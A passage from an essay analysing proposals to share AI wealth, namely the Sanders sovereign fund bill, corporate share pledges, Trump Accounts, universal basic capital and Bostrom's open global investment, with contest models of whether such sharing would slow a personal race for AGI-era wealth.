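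All these sums assume that share prices would not react to the plan. A 5 percent gift might barely move them. The Sanders bill, however, would give half the votes to a commission that is free to put other goals ahead of profit, so investors would probably pay less for the shares. If they paid 30 percent less, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and the yearly payment would fall to about $720.

Even the full $1,030 a year is small compared with a wage. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so $350 billion would replace about 3 percent of their pay. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would take a fund of roughly $82 trillion, nearly twelve times the size of the one Sanders describes. The payments would grow if AI companies grew, and companies might be worth that much in a world with AGI. At today's values, a family of four would receive over $4,000 a year,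 which would help but would not end anyone's worry about losing a career.

The Sanders bill would reduce the rewards at the top more than a 5 percent fund would. Each share would be worth at most half as much to an engineer who joins an AI company for its stock or an investor looking for the next big winner. A 5 percent fund would leave both with almost everything they are competing for.

### Owning and regulating the same companies

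A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they do well, and it also writes the rules they must follow. DeHaven lists the roles that would conflict: the government buys from AI companies, taxes, subsidises and investigates them, and can prosecute them.

Tom's Hardware notes that the OpenAI offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in the next such decision. Voters would have one too, because a safety rule that cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10 percent would lower each American's yearly payment by about $103. The companies would surely tell voters about that loss. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership entangles company valuations with the public interest, though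 it opposes neither a sovereign wealth fund nor taking stock outright.

This conflict is partly a matter of degree. The federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so it already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. A 5 percent stake would add little to that interest, but a 50 percent stake would add a great deal. The larger stake would also make the interest easier for voters to see, because everyone could look up the share price.

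One remedy is to separate the fund's managers from politicians. The Hoover Institution describes how Canada does this with its national pension fund. A board appoints the managers and sets investment policy, the law keeps the assets apart from the government's finances, and any change to that law needs broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund has a strong reputation as well, yet its parliament still argues about which companies the fund should exclude and how it should vote its shares.

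This kind of separation protects companies from political interference, but lawmakers and voters still have an interest in a high share price. Non-voting shares would not change that interest either, because they would remove the government's power inside the company but leave it with the same financial stake.

Sanders wants an active fund, with votes the public can use to block harmful decisions and, if necessary, slow AI down. His bill therefore frees the fund's directors from the duty to put shareholders first. This is a serious answer to the objection, since a director who may put safety above profit has less reason to oppose a safety rule. But a fund that used its votes to slow the companies down would probably have less to pay out. Congress, which would share control over who sits on the commission, could also come to prefer the payments.

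The power would also pass to whoever won the next election. The Nation (2026) defends government stakes by noting how quickly the Trump administration used its partial control of US Steel to make the company reopen a plant in Illinois. A different government could use the same control to close one. Sacks opposed stakes in AI companies partly because of what Democrats might do with them. A fund that gives politicians votes in every large AI company also makes political connections more valuable, which matters to someone deciding whether to seek friends near power.

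Another problem is that the fund would own half of every large competitor, so it would gain little when one beat another. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, still expects government directors to create perverse incentives.

### Payments that rise and fall with AI shares

AI companies are expensive and their prospects are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service compares the current investment boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, both of which ended in steep falls. A July 2026 article in Fortune asks what would happen to a public fund if the companies proved unprofitable.

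Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would not lose a purchase price, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But households that had come to rely on the payment would still be hurt if the payment shrank.

The bill smooths the payments a little by using the fund's average value over the fiscal year. If a $7 trillion fund lost half its value midway through a year, the payment would fall from $1,030 to about $770 that year and to about $515 the next. A five-year average would keep the second payment at about $875. But the fund would then be paying out 8.5 percent of its remaining value, and it would draw down its capital if share prices did not recover.

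Spreading the investments, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce swings in the fund's value. A fund that also held banks, shops and farms would lose less if AI disappointed, but it would also gain less if AI companies took over much of the economy, which is the outcome people in the personal race fear.

The link to AI shares is partly an advantage, because it would make the fund work like insurance against AGI. If AI replaced most workers and its makers became enormously profitable, a fund concentrated in AI shares would pay the most just when wages disappeared. If AI fell short of expectations, the payments would shrink, but people would still have their jobs.

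Shares in AI developers might not insure workers against losing their jobs, because AI could replace many workers without making its developers rich. This could happen if fierce competition pushed the price of AI close to its cost. Customers would then gain from cheap AI, while displaced workers held shares worth little. The Sanders bill reduces some of this risk by including makers of chips and robots, but it leaves out landowners and the many ordinary businesses that would profit from cheaper labour.

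### Shares in exchange for lighter rules

Prospect suspects that a public stake would mainly help AI companies avoid regulation and might even amount to a bribe. According to The Next Web, Sanders took a similar view in a meeting with Altman, dismissing a voluntary offer of 5 percent of profits as an attempt to buy off the public.

The suspicion is reasonable. If a company gives away 5 percent of its shares, its owners keep 95 percent, so they come out ahead if the gift raises the company's value by more than about 5.3 percent. Avoiding a strict law, or getting permission to release a model a few months sooner, could easily be worth that much. Under a 50 percent levy, the company's value would have to double for the owners to break even, so it is hard to see the Sanders bill as a good deal for the industry.

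This doesn't prove that OpenAI made its offer to gain protection. Altman proposed taxing companies in shares in 2021, long before the current talks, and OpenAI's April paper also supports regulation to prevent harm. The offer would be easier to trust if, instead of one company making a private deal with one president, Congress set one rate for all companies and a separate agency kept the power to delay models. A company would then have nothing to bargain with.

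The Sanders levy is compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge it as unconstitutional. The case for the bill is that AI is a public resource, because developers trained it on books, art, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced. DeHaven rejects the comparison with oil because the government never owned those works. The training data argument gives a reason for AI companies to owe the public something, but it does not explain why the amount should be half, or why a maker of robots or data centre equipment should owe as much as a company that trained its model on other people's writing.

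Nobody could safely base plans on the money until courts settled the matter. A 5 percent gift would face fewer legal obstacles, but it would be too small to base plans on.

### People outside the country

The Sanders bill's findings trace the value of AI to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth must benefit humanity. But the payments would go to the American people, who are about 4 percent of humanity. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped to train a model would receive nothing. Within the United States, OpenAI's fund is for every *citizen*, while the Sanders bill aims at a decent living standard for every man, woman and child in the country. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper deals mostly with the United States but adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global."

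Other countries could set up their own funds, and in Britain the Labour politician Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and Britain cannot easily order them to issue new shares. A British fund would have to buy shares at the market price, tax AI sales in Britain, or take stakes in smaller British firms. If it paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would need about £1.4 trillion to give each of Britain's roughly 69 million people £1,000 a year.

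Britain's existing fund is much smaller and serves another purpose. In 2026 the government launched a £500 million venture fund to support British AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about £7 per person, so an annual payout of 5 percent would give each person 36 pence a year.

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, proposes a global dividend instead. The idea resembles the trust for every living person that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched in 2020. Independent trustees would manage the money, and a person's share would not depend on whether their country had a successful AI industry. Because no world government can levy a tax, the trust would have to rely on voluntary promises from companies, or on governments willing to send part of their AI revenue abroad.

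If the trust held the entire $7 trillion of the Sanders fund for the world's 8.3 billion people, each person would own about $840 and receive $42 a year. With $800 billion, each would receive about $5 a year. If Anthropic's 5 percent pledge went to the trust at the December share price, the yearly payment would be 66 cents each. To pay everyone a dollar a day, the trust would need about $61 trillion.

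The trust could do far more for each person if it paid fewer people. If it gave the $350 billion a year only to the poorest tenth of the world, each person would get about $420 a year, or more than a dollar a day, a large rise in income for many. That would be a better use of the money by most standards, but it would not be a universal stake, and it would give the people now hurrying into AI companies nothing to fall back on.

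A national fund, by contrast, concentrates the money in a rich country where much of the race is happening, and leaves the rest of the world to depend on whatever its own governments can raise. An engineer in Nairobi or Manchester who expects AGI soon would still have the same reasons to hurry, and perhaps one more, since American citizenship would now come with a share in the companies.

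## Capital that each person would own directly

Universal basic capital would put company shares or other assets in each person's own name instead of in a national fund. Alaskans get a yearly dividend from their state's oil fund, but they can't sell their part of the fund or leave it to their children, and the legislature sets the amount. Someone with a personal account could in principle sell the shares, borrow against them or pass them on, and would not have to wait for a yearly vote.

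The idea is older than AI. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the pamphleteer Thomas Paine argued that landowners owed everyone else compensation for land that had once been common, and proposed paying each person £15 at age 21 from a tax on inheritances. The economist James Meade worried in 1964 that automation would enrich a few owners and push many others into serving them, and he wanted to spread property widely enough to prevent this. Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, pioneered employee share ownership plans in the 1950s. In a typical plan, a trust borrows money to buy company shares for the workers and repays the loan from the company's earnings. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving young Americans $80,000 each as they became adults. A 2 percent wealth tax would fund the grants at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the money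 at death.

### Shares instead of an income

*Universal Basic Capital*, by Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels, applies the idea to AI. Berggruen is an investor, and Gardels edits *Noema*, the magazine of the think tank they founded, the Berggruen Institute. They expect AI to shift income from workers to owners, and the richest tenth of Americans already own 93 percent of the country's shares. A universal basic income would move some money from owners to everyone else each year, but the owners would keep their shares and the gap would reopen. Berggruen and Gardels would rather give people assets at the start and let the returns build up. They also think basic income divides a society into givers and takers, while shared ownership gives everyone an interest in the same companies.

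Advocates of direct ownership overstate its contrast with a basic income. Somebody has to give up the shares, so a levy paid in shares redistributes wealth just as a tax redistributes income. But if Congress repealed the levy, people would keep any shares they had already received and not sold, whereas basic income payments would stop if Congress repealed the tax that funds them.

Several existing schemes that Berggruen and Gardels admire depend on wages. Australian employers must pay into retirement accounts for their workers, and those accounts now hold about $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Such schemes work only while people have jobs, so in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Gardels presents the Australian model as a way to build up assets before AI takes many jobs.

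Saving is also hard for people with nothing to spare. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and conclude that the government must provide the first deposit. One possible source is a "data dividend" from technology companies. Using 2021 figures, consultants estimated in a study for the Berggruen Institute that a 1 percent tax on revenue from targeted advertising, online marketplaces and sales of personal data would have raised $434 million a year in California, or about $11 per resident. The tax would raise more today, especially if it also covered AI models, but it would have to raise a hundred times as much to give each resident about $1,100 a year.

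Alternatively, the government could lend each child $1,000 at birth, interest-free, and the child would repay it out of the investment at 18. The government could then lend the money again, but the child would keep only the growth. If share prices had fallen by then, the government would have to forgive part of the loan or let an 18-year-old start adult life in debt.

### What California and Washington have done

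California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI and jobs in May 2026. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), it directs the state to explore "universal basic capital concepts", but that phrase does not appear in the order itself, the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026). The closest provisions call for agencies to review severance pay that includes company stock and to support employee-owned businesses, which would give shares to current or former employees of certain companies. Another provision calls for options that could include directing part of AI companies' revenue towards uses of AI that benefit the public but would not be profitable on their own. None of these measures would give every Californian capital. The severance review was due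 to the governor in mid-November, but the order doesn't require it to be published.

The federal government has gone further, though only for children. A law of July 2025 created Trump Accounts, a type of individual retirement account (IRA). A parent can open one for any child with a Social Security number before the year the child turns 18 (Internal Revenue Service [IRS], 2026). If the child is a citizen born from 2025 through 2028, the parent can also claim $1,000 from the government. Families and employers may together contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to an IRS notice.

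In October the government automatically enrolled about 70 million children in Trump Accounts (Cirrone, 2026, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*). Parents still have to claim an account before they can use the money, and some may not know that it exists (PBS News, 2026, *Your child may be automatically enrolled in a Trump Account*). The accounts' total passed $9 billion by December 1 (White House, 2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*). Divided equally among the enrolled children, that would be about $130 each.

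Some of the money comes from donors. According to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026), Elon Musk first promised one SpaceX share for every American child, but the promise is now two shares for every *active* Trump Account. Children whose parents never claim an account may therefore miss out.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Trump accounts "the beginning of a shareholder economy", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Bessent sees more private contributions flowing into ‘Trump accounts’ for children*. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Bessent favoured adding shares in AI companies to the accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted any such shares to go to a kind of sovereign wealth fund. The administration had not chosen between the two options.

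If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5 percent of their shares, together worth roughly $153 billion, 70 million children would get about $2,190 each. With OpenAI's shares alone, each child would get about $610. A parent might worry a little less about a child's future, but the roughly 270 million Americans without an account would receive nothing, including nearly everyone now deciding whether to hurry into the AI industry.

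### Which assets, and who votes

Bessent's idea also faces a legal obstacle. Until the year a child turns 18, a Trump Account may hold only low-fee funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American shares. The IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026) explains that a fund tracking one industry does not qualify. A child's account therefore could not hold OpenAI shares directly or a fund of only AI companies. The Treasury would have to sell the shares and put the proceeds into index funds, or Congress would have to change the law. The same problem affects gifts like Musk's. The Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) invites donations of public companies' shares but does not explain how an account could keep them.

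An index fund may still be a reasonable way to own part of AI. The S&P 500 gives more weight to more valuable companies, so if AI firms came to dominate the stock market, they would also dominate a fund tracking the index, without anyone having to pick the winners. The main weakness of such a fund is that it buys companies only after they list their shares. Most of Anthropic's gains up to that point went to founders, staff and private investors, and index funds shared in them only through listed investors such as Amazon. A levy that private companies paid in shares would give the public a stake earlier.

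People who invest through index funds also receive the profits from their shares without voting them, because the fund's manager casts the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three such managers, together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, according to Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Universal accounts invested in index funds would add to these managers' voting power.

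Gardels likes personal accounts partly because the state would collect the shares without owning them. That would avoid the problem of a government commission voting half the shares in every large AI company. But personal capital can spread profits much more easily than control. If 340 million people held the votes directly, few would study the ballot questions, and at Anthropic the co-founders' company could outvote all of them on most matters.

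### A stake sold at eighteen

Suppose a girl called Ruth is born in 2026 and receives the government's $1,000. Bessent expects such a deposit to exceed $600,000 by retirement, according to Fox Business' *Bessent unveils 'Trump account' details, announces philanthropic challenge*. He assumes that shares will keep growing by 10.5 percent a year, their average since the 1950s. At that rate, Ruth would have about $6,000 at 18. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, her money at 65 would buy less than $100,000 buys today.

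Ruth can't withdraw anything before then. Afterwards the account becomes an ordinary IRA, with the usual tax and penalties for early withdrawals, according to PLANADVISER, a trade publication on retirement plans. She takes out everything at 18 to buy a used car, and the standard 10 percent penalty leaves her with $5,400 before income tax.

If the car gets her to a job she could not otherwise reach, she may have made a good decision, because her wages could soon exceed what the fund would have earned. But suppose AGI arrives when she is 25, her job disappears and share prices triple. She has no wage and no shares, and the gain has gone to whoever bought them, most likely someone who already had savings. If many 18-year-olds sold their shares, ownership would return to the people who had it before. Something similar happened in Russia after 1992, when the government gave citizens vouchers for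 shares in state companies. Many quickly sold theirs for cash, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry.

A ban on selling would prevent this, but owners could not use the money until the ban ended. In one plan that Gardels describes, large listed companies would give a sovereign wealth fund shares worth 2 percent of their value each year. American adults who vote would receive accounts that track the stock market and would have to hold them for at least 20 years. If Ruth had to leave her $6,000 alone from 18 to 38, it would grow to about $44,000 at Bessent's rate.

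But suppose Ruth also has a credit card debt at 20 percent interest that she can't pay off. A debt of $1,150 would grow to the same $44,000 over those 20 years. She would do as well with $1,150 now as with $6,000 that she can't touch. The ban therefore makes the stake worth less than a fifth of its market price to her. A classmate with no debts, who would have left the money in shares anyway, loses nothing. The ban costs people the most when they can borrow only at high rates, and these are mostly the people the scheme is supposed to help.

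Ruth also gains, because relatives and swindlers can't talk her out of the shares, and she will still own them if her wages disappear. This matters for the personal race because a stake that people can sell at any time does not guarantee them a floor. They may have sold it before they need it. Some might sell a safe index fund to gamble on the next AI company, in which case the scheme would be funding the race.

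The ban would have to cover loans as well. Otherwise Ruth could borrow $5,000 against her shares, fail to repay it and let the lender take them.

A fixed 20-year period would also work badly if AGI arrived in the third year, because Ruth would spend the next 17 years with valuable shares and nothing to live on. Dividends might not help her. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Mueller that he doesn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time."

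A better rule would let people sell only a small part of their shares each year, perhaps 5 percent. Ruth could spend $300 in the first year and still own $5,700 in shares. This would protect the stake without making it useless, though $300 wouldn't keep anyone from hurrying. The rule would also make personal capital very similar to a public fund. If the shares in the Sanders plan went into personal accounts, each person could sell about $1,030 worth in the first year, the same amount the fund would pay.

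The main remaining advantage is that the money would not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Congress could still change the rules or stop adding money, as Britain did when it closed its Child Trust Fund to new children in 2011.

### People who arrive later

Under present law, children born after December 2028 cannot receive the government's $1,000. Gardels suggests funding later payments with a yearly levy of 1 percent on the market value of large technology companies, which the companies could pay in shares.

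A one-time gift of AI shares to everyone alive would create a much larger gap between generations. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so after 20 years about 72 million people would own nothing except what their parents gave them. If AGI had arrived by then, they could not save from wages either. Their parents might reasonably keep hurrying to build up capital for them.

One solution is to return each stake to a common pool when its owner dies. About 3.1 million Americans die each year, so the returned stakes would cover roughly 86 percent of newborns. This would work at any share price if the owners had not sold. But it would remove one of the attractions of owning shares, which is being able to leave them to one's children.

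Immigrants would also need a stake, either on arrival or after a waiting period. Gardels's condition that adults vote in elections would exclude every immigrant who had not become a citizen and the roughly one third of eligible Americans who did not vote in 2024. A scheme with that condition would not be universal, and people who lost their stake for missing an election would have no floor.

Trump Accounts would also carry today's inequality into the next generation. Ruth would have about $6,000 at 18 if her parents can add nothing, while a child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year would have about $246,000 at the same rate of growth. Parents who expect AGI to freeze everyone's position now have a tax-favoured account in which to build up capital for a child before AGI arrives.

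### Letting everyone buy in

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom describes a different kind of broad ownership, which he calls open global investment. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the company or companies that develop AGI, but would not be given any. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or tax them punitively. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model, and he offers the model partly as a reason not to nationalise AI.

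The companies could issue different classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, all classes receive part of the profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could receive Class C. Foreigners could own a large part of the company, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

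Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widespread, but these share classes could distribute the two very differently. If 90 percent of the shares were Class A, 9 percent Class B and 1 percent Class C, Class C holders would receive 1 percent of the profits and cast about 85 percent of the votes.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than a national project. If the American government owned the only AGI project and every American had an equal stake in it, the other 95.8 percent of humanity would have no stake, and the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

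That estimate may be too low. Bostrom starts from the Gini for all wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. But Trammell and Patel put the figure for shares in public companies at well over 0.9 within the United States alone, and many people in poorer countries own no shares at all. Their effect is easy to calculate:

global Gini = z + (1 − z) × g

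Here z is the fraction of people who own no shares, and g is the Gini among those who do. If four people in five own none and g is 0.8, the overall Gini is 0.96, the same as for the national project. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds hold shares for many people who have none in their own names, which lowers the figure. It could be higher or lower than the national project's.

A single number also doesn't show who would gain. A poor American would have an equal stake in the national project but might own nothing under open investment. A poor Kenyan would own nothing in either case, although Bostrom points out that governments in many countries could tax their residents' gains from AI shares and spend the money on people who have no shares.

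Bostrom also thinks that wide ownership could make rival countries less willing to race. If Chinese investors and officials owned part of an American AGI company, they would profit from its success and have some say in its decisions. He concedes that this is not nearly enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, because the United States could still refuse to sell them its best systems, and dividends would not make up for military weakness. He expects shared ownership to reduce rivals' urgency a little at most, unless the danger of racing became so obvious that they were already looking for a reason to stop. His claim is about states, so it supports the argument about individuals only by analogy.

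In a passage closer to the personal race, Bostrom considers a future so rich that even a tiny share would satisfy almost any wish that doesn't depend on having more than others. People might not believe in such a future enough to be comforted by it in advance, and might take desperate steps to get a larger share. He suggests that they would be more reassured by owning a clear stake in AI companies and watching its value rise. He gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible, and it applies equally to shares that people are given. It is a point in favour of personal accounts over a public fund, because people can see the balance of their own account.

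People without savings can't buy this reassurance. If AI shares rose tenfold, someone who had invested $500 would gain $4,500, and someone who had invested $500,000 would gain $4.5 million. Bostrom accepts that the poor would have little influence, but argues that a closed national project or a private company might leave them with even less. That is a fair defence of open investment against those two alternatives, but it doesn't show that the model would guarantee anyone a minimum unless an institution bought shares for people who can't afford them. Governments, charities and religious organisations could do this.

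Open investment could also intensify the personal race. When people must buy their stake, they have a reason to earn, save and borrow as much as they can before prices rise. The households in Maresca's model save far too much for a similar reason. Equal grants would remove that incentive.

Open markets would make the contest depend less on connections and more on money, because someone who can buy AI shares through an ordinary broker has less need to know a founder or work at an AI company. This would help a nurse with $20,000 in savings, but not people who have no savings.

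Some critics also object that the model would protect the fortunes of founders and early investors who, in their view, made the world more dangerous by developing AI so quickly. Bostrom's model would allow somewhat higher taxes on enormous gains, but not taking half of each company's shares, as Sanders proposes, because investors need to trust that they can keep what they buy. A government that wanted both universal capital and open investment would therefore have to distribute the public's shares first and promise to protect everyone's property afterwards. If it made the promise first, it could later give shares to people without savings only by buying those shares at the market price or breaking the promise.

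## How far sharing narrows the gap between winning and losing

All the schemes described so far give something to people who lose the contest for position, take something from people who win it, or both. They can slow the personal race only if they make competing less worthwhile. In economists' models of contests, a smaller gap between winning and losing usually leads to less effort, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how people value extra money.

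### A raffle for one prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model of a contest that works like a raffle. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes its simplest form, in which each of n players buys tickets, one ticket wins, and nobody gets a refund. In the personal race, the tickets stand for whatever people give up to get ahead, such as free time or savings. Players compete for the prize gap, the difference between what a winner has and what a loser has, because everyone gets at least what a loser has.

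The players are risk-neutral, which means that they value a one-in-ten chance of $10 million exactly as much as $1 million in cash. Each keeps buying tickets until another dollar's worth adds only one dollar to their expected winnings. When everyone does this, the result is:

spending per player = (n − 1) / n² × prize gap

Suppose ten people compete and the winner ends up $10 million richer than the losers. Each player spends 9% of that gap, or $900,000, for a total of $9 million. Each still has a one-in-ten chance of winning, as if nobody had spent anything, but now expects to come out only $100,000 ahead instead of $1 million. With a hundred players, each would spend just $99,000, but the total would rise to $9.9 million.

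If the ten players agree to share half the prize equally, each is sure of $500,000 and competes for the remaining $5 million, so spending falls by half, to $450,000 each. The worked example in the Windfall Clause has an effective rate of 9.8 percent. If sharing narrowed the prize gap by only that much, each player would still spend about $812,000.

Spending in this model depends only on the gap between winning and losing. If the players burned half the prize instead of sharing it, they would still spend $450,000 each but end up much poorer. If an outsider gave every player the same sum, win or lose, their spending would not change.

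Less effort is also not always better. Sheremeta notes that society may want firms to spend heavily on a patent race, because the research can benefit others. An engineer who works late to get a promotion may produce something useful, but someone who spends months trying to get into a private share sale mostly changes who owns the shares.

In laboratory versions of this contest, people usually spend more than the formula predicts, by a median of 72 percent across the experiments Sheremeta reviews. Some players are probably confused. But in one experiment, more than 40 percent of players paid for a chance to win a prize of zero, which suggests that some people enjoy winning for its own sake.

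A government can't share the pleasure of winning along with the money. In the extreme case where this pleasure explained the entire 72 percent, the ten players would act as if the prize were worth $17.2 million, of which only $10 million was money. Sharing half the money would then reduce their spending by 29 percent instead of 50 percent.

### What an extra dollar is worth

Risk neutrality poorly describes someone who fears poverty. An extra $10,000 matters much more to most people when they have almost nothing than when they are millionaires. A payment to everyone can therefore weaken the motive to compete even if it leaves the dollar gap between winning and losing unchanged.

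Suppose that after AGI, losers live on $10,000 a year and winners on $10 million. A fund then pays everyone $50,000 a year, so losers have $60,000 and winners have $10.05 million. The income gap is still $9.99 million, but the gap in *utility*, the economists' term for how much an outcome is worth to a person, may have changed a great deal.

If utility is linear, every dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, and the gap in utility is as large as before.

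If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of income adds the same utility, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 is as good as going from $5 million to $10 million. Paying $50,000 to both a winner with $10 million and a loser with $10,000 reduces the utility gap between them from ln(10,000,000 / 10,000) = 6.91 to ln(10,050,000 / 60,000) = 5.12, or by about 26 percent.

If utility is −1/c, where c is the amount a person can spend, extra money loses its value even faster. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $20,000 to infinite wealth. The payment then narrows the gap between winning and losing by about 83 percent, because almost all of this person's gain from winning came from escaping poverty, and the payment is enough to provide most of that gain.

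If people care only about rank, the gap doesn't change at all, because the winners are still ahead.

Research on contests uses both curves. Households in Maresca's model of saving before AGI have logarithmic utility, and one example in Schroyen and Treich's *The Power of Money* (2016) uses −1/c. If people compete by working, and each extra hour is equally unpleasant, their effort in Tullock's raffle falls by the same percentage as the utility gap between winning and losing. So the same $50,000 could eliminate most of the effort in the race or have no effect on it.

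This payment is also far larger than any of the American proposals would provide. Paying $50,000 a year to 340 million people would cost $17 trillion, well above the total pay of American workers. The Sanders fund's $1,030 a year would narrow the gap by 1.4 percent if utility is logarithmic and by 9 percent if it is −1/c.

The effect also depends on how much income people expect to have if they lose. If even the losers were rich, as Scott Alexander expects, and had $200,000 a year instead of $10,000, the $50,000 payment would narrow the gap by only 6 percent with logarithmic utility and by 20 percent with −1/c utility. A floor narrows the gap most for people who fear destitution. Many people now hurrying to join AI companies have little reason to expect destitution, although some may fear it anyway.

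### Raising the floor or taxing the prize

A government could also narrow the gap by taking money from the winners. The table compares this with the $50,000 payment. It also shows a rough version of the Sanders bill, which would pay everyone $1,030 and halve the value of each AI share. For simplicity, all of a winner's income in the table comes from AI shares.

| How people value money | Fall in the gap if everyone gets $50,000 | Fall if winners lose half their income | Fall if everyone gets $1,030 and winners lose half |
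|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 26% | 10% | 11% |
| −1/c | 83% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Rank only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the tax matters to a person with linear utility, but it has almost no effect on a person with −1/c utility, who would gain little from the second $5 million anyway. A government that doesn't know which utility function people have therefore has good reason to combine the tax with a payment. Even so, the rough version of the Sanders bill has a large effect only on people with linear utility. Everyone else would have nearly as much reason to compete as before, mainly because the $1,030 payment is too little to live on.

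A tax on the prize also has a weaker effect when the prize is very large. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent Dissipation in Share Contests*, study contests in which everyone gets a slice of the prize in proportion to their effort. A scramble for AI shares resembles this more than it resembles a raffle with a single winner. If each unit of effort costs one unit of utility, the result is:

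effort per person = (n − 1) / n² × prize × value of one more dollar to a person who already has an equal slice

When the prize is huge, each share is already large, so another dollar is worth little and people put in less effort relative to the size of the prize. If utility is the square root of money, halving the prize reduces effort by only 29 percent, and cutting it by 9.8 percent, the effective rate in the Windfall Clause example, reduces effort by 5 percent.

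The effect on effort also depends on who receives the money. Suppose the government takes half the prize and returns it to the contestants in equal parts. Each ends up with the same share as before, so another dollar is worth just as much to them, and their effort falls by the full 50 percent. If the government gives the money to strangers instead, the contestants become poorer and another dollar is worth more to them, so their effort falls by only 29 percent.

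A national fund would be closer to the second case. It would divide the money among 340 million people, and only a small minority of them are racing for a place in the AI industry. A scheme can therefore be very generous and still do little to calm the people competing hardest. That isn't an argument against paying everyone else, who may need the money much more.

### Competing with work or with savings

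When people compete with money, a floor also makes it easier for them to compete. Someone with extra income can more easily put $20,000 into a risky start-up, but will find a late night at the office just as tiring. Schroyen and Treich analyse contests between two players and find that wealth has two opposing effects. A richer person benefits less from winning a given sum, but also gives up less by spending money to win.

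Schroyen and Treich study three kinds of contest. When players work to win money, making both richer reduces their effort. When they spend money to win something like prestige, making both richer increases their spending. When they spend money to win money, the two effects can cancel out, but spending rises if players become more cautious when the rest of their income is riskier, a condition Schroyen and Treich find intuitive. In their example with logarithmic utility and a prize of 10, raising each player's wealth from 10 to 18 increases combined spending from about 6.6 to 7.2.

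The personal race includes all three kinds of contest. An engineer who works weekends to earn a promotion and company stock might work fewer weekends after receiving a grant of capital. An investor might use the same grant to buy more AI shares, and someone who wants influence might donate it to a politician.

Starting a dividend only after AGI arrives can prevent part of this problem. In Schroyen and Treich's model, players have their extra wealth while they are still competing. People can't spend a future dividend on competing now unless they borrow against it, but if they trust that it will come, it still makes winning less valuable.

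*Which Inequality?* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2010) gives another reason to care about timing. It models a tournament in which a large population competes for a fixed set of rewards, such as good jobs or university places. People start with different endowments of wealth or talent and decide how much to spend on competing and how much to enjoy privately. The best performer gets the best reward, the second-best gets the next one, and so on. In the equilibrium the paper studies, everyone works harder than they would if they were simply given the reward they end up with, and everyone finishes at the rank where they started.

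Making the *rewards* more equal reduces effort among people in the lower and middle ranks, because they gain less from moving up a place. Making the *endowments* more equal increases their effort, because everyone has more reason to try harder when rivals are closer together. Saving an extra $5,000 won't help you overtake someone who has $50,000 more than you, but it will if the difference is $4,000.

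Universal basic capital could speed up the race or slow it down, depending on when people can sell their shares. Shares they can sell before AGI add to what they can compete with, so they are part of the endowment, and a $10,000 grant of them could speed up the race. The same grant could slow the race if people must hold the shares until after AGI, because it would then be closer to a reward.

The tournament model only partly fits the personal race, because it has a fixed number of indivisible rewards, while much of the wealth from AGI could be divided in any proportion. But it is a good model of the contest for scarce positions, such as the few thousand jobs that come with valuable shares in a leading AI company.

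### Partial sharing in a model of saving

Maresca's model is the closest of these to the personal race, but its results leave out partial sharing. One of its equations gives a clue about what partial sharing would do. It shows how much extra value a household sees in a dollar of capital because that dollar will bring a larger share of AI labour:

extra value = p × λ / k × discounted value of future income from AI labour

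Here p is the chance that AGI arrives next year, k is the household's capital, and λ, as before, sets how strongly the household's AI labour depends on its wealth.

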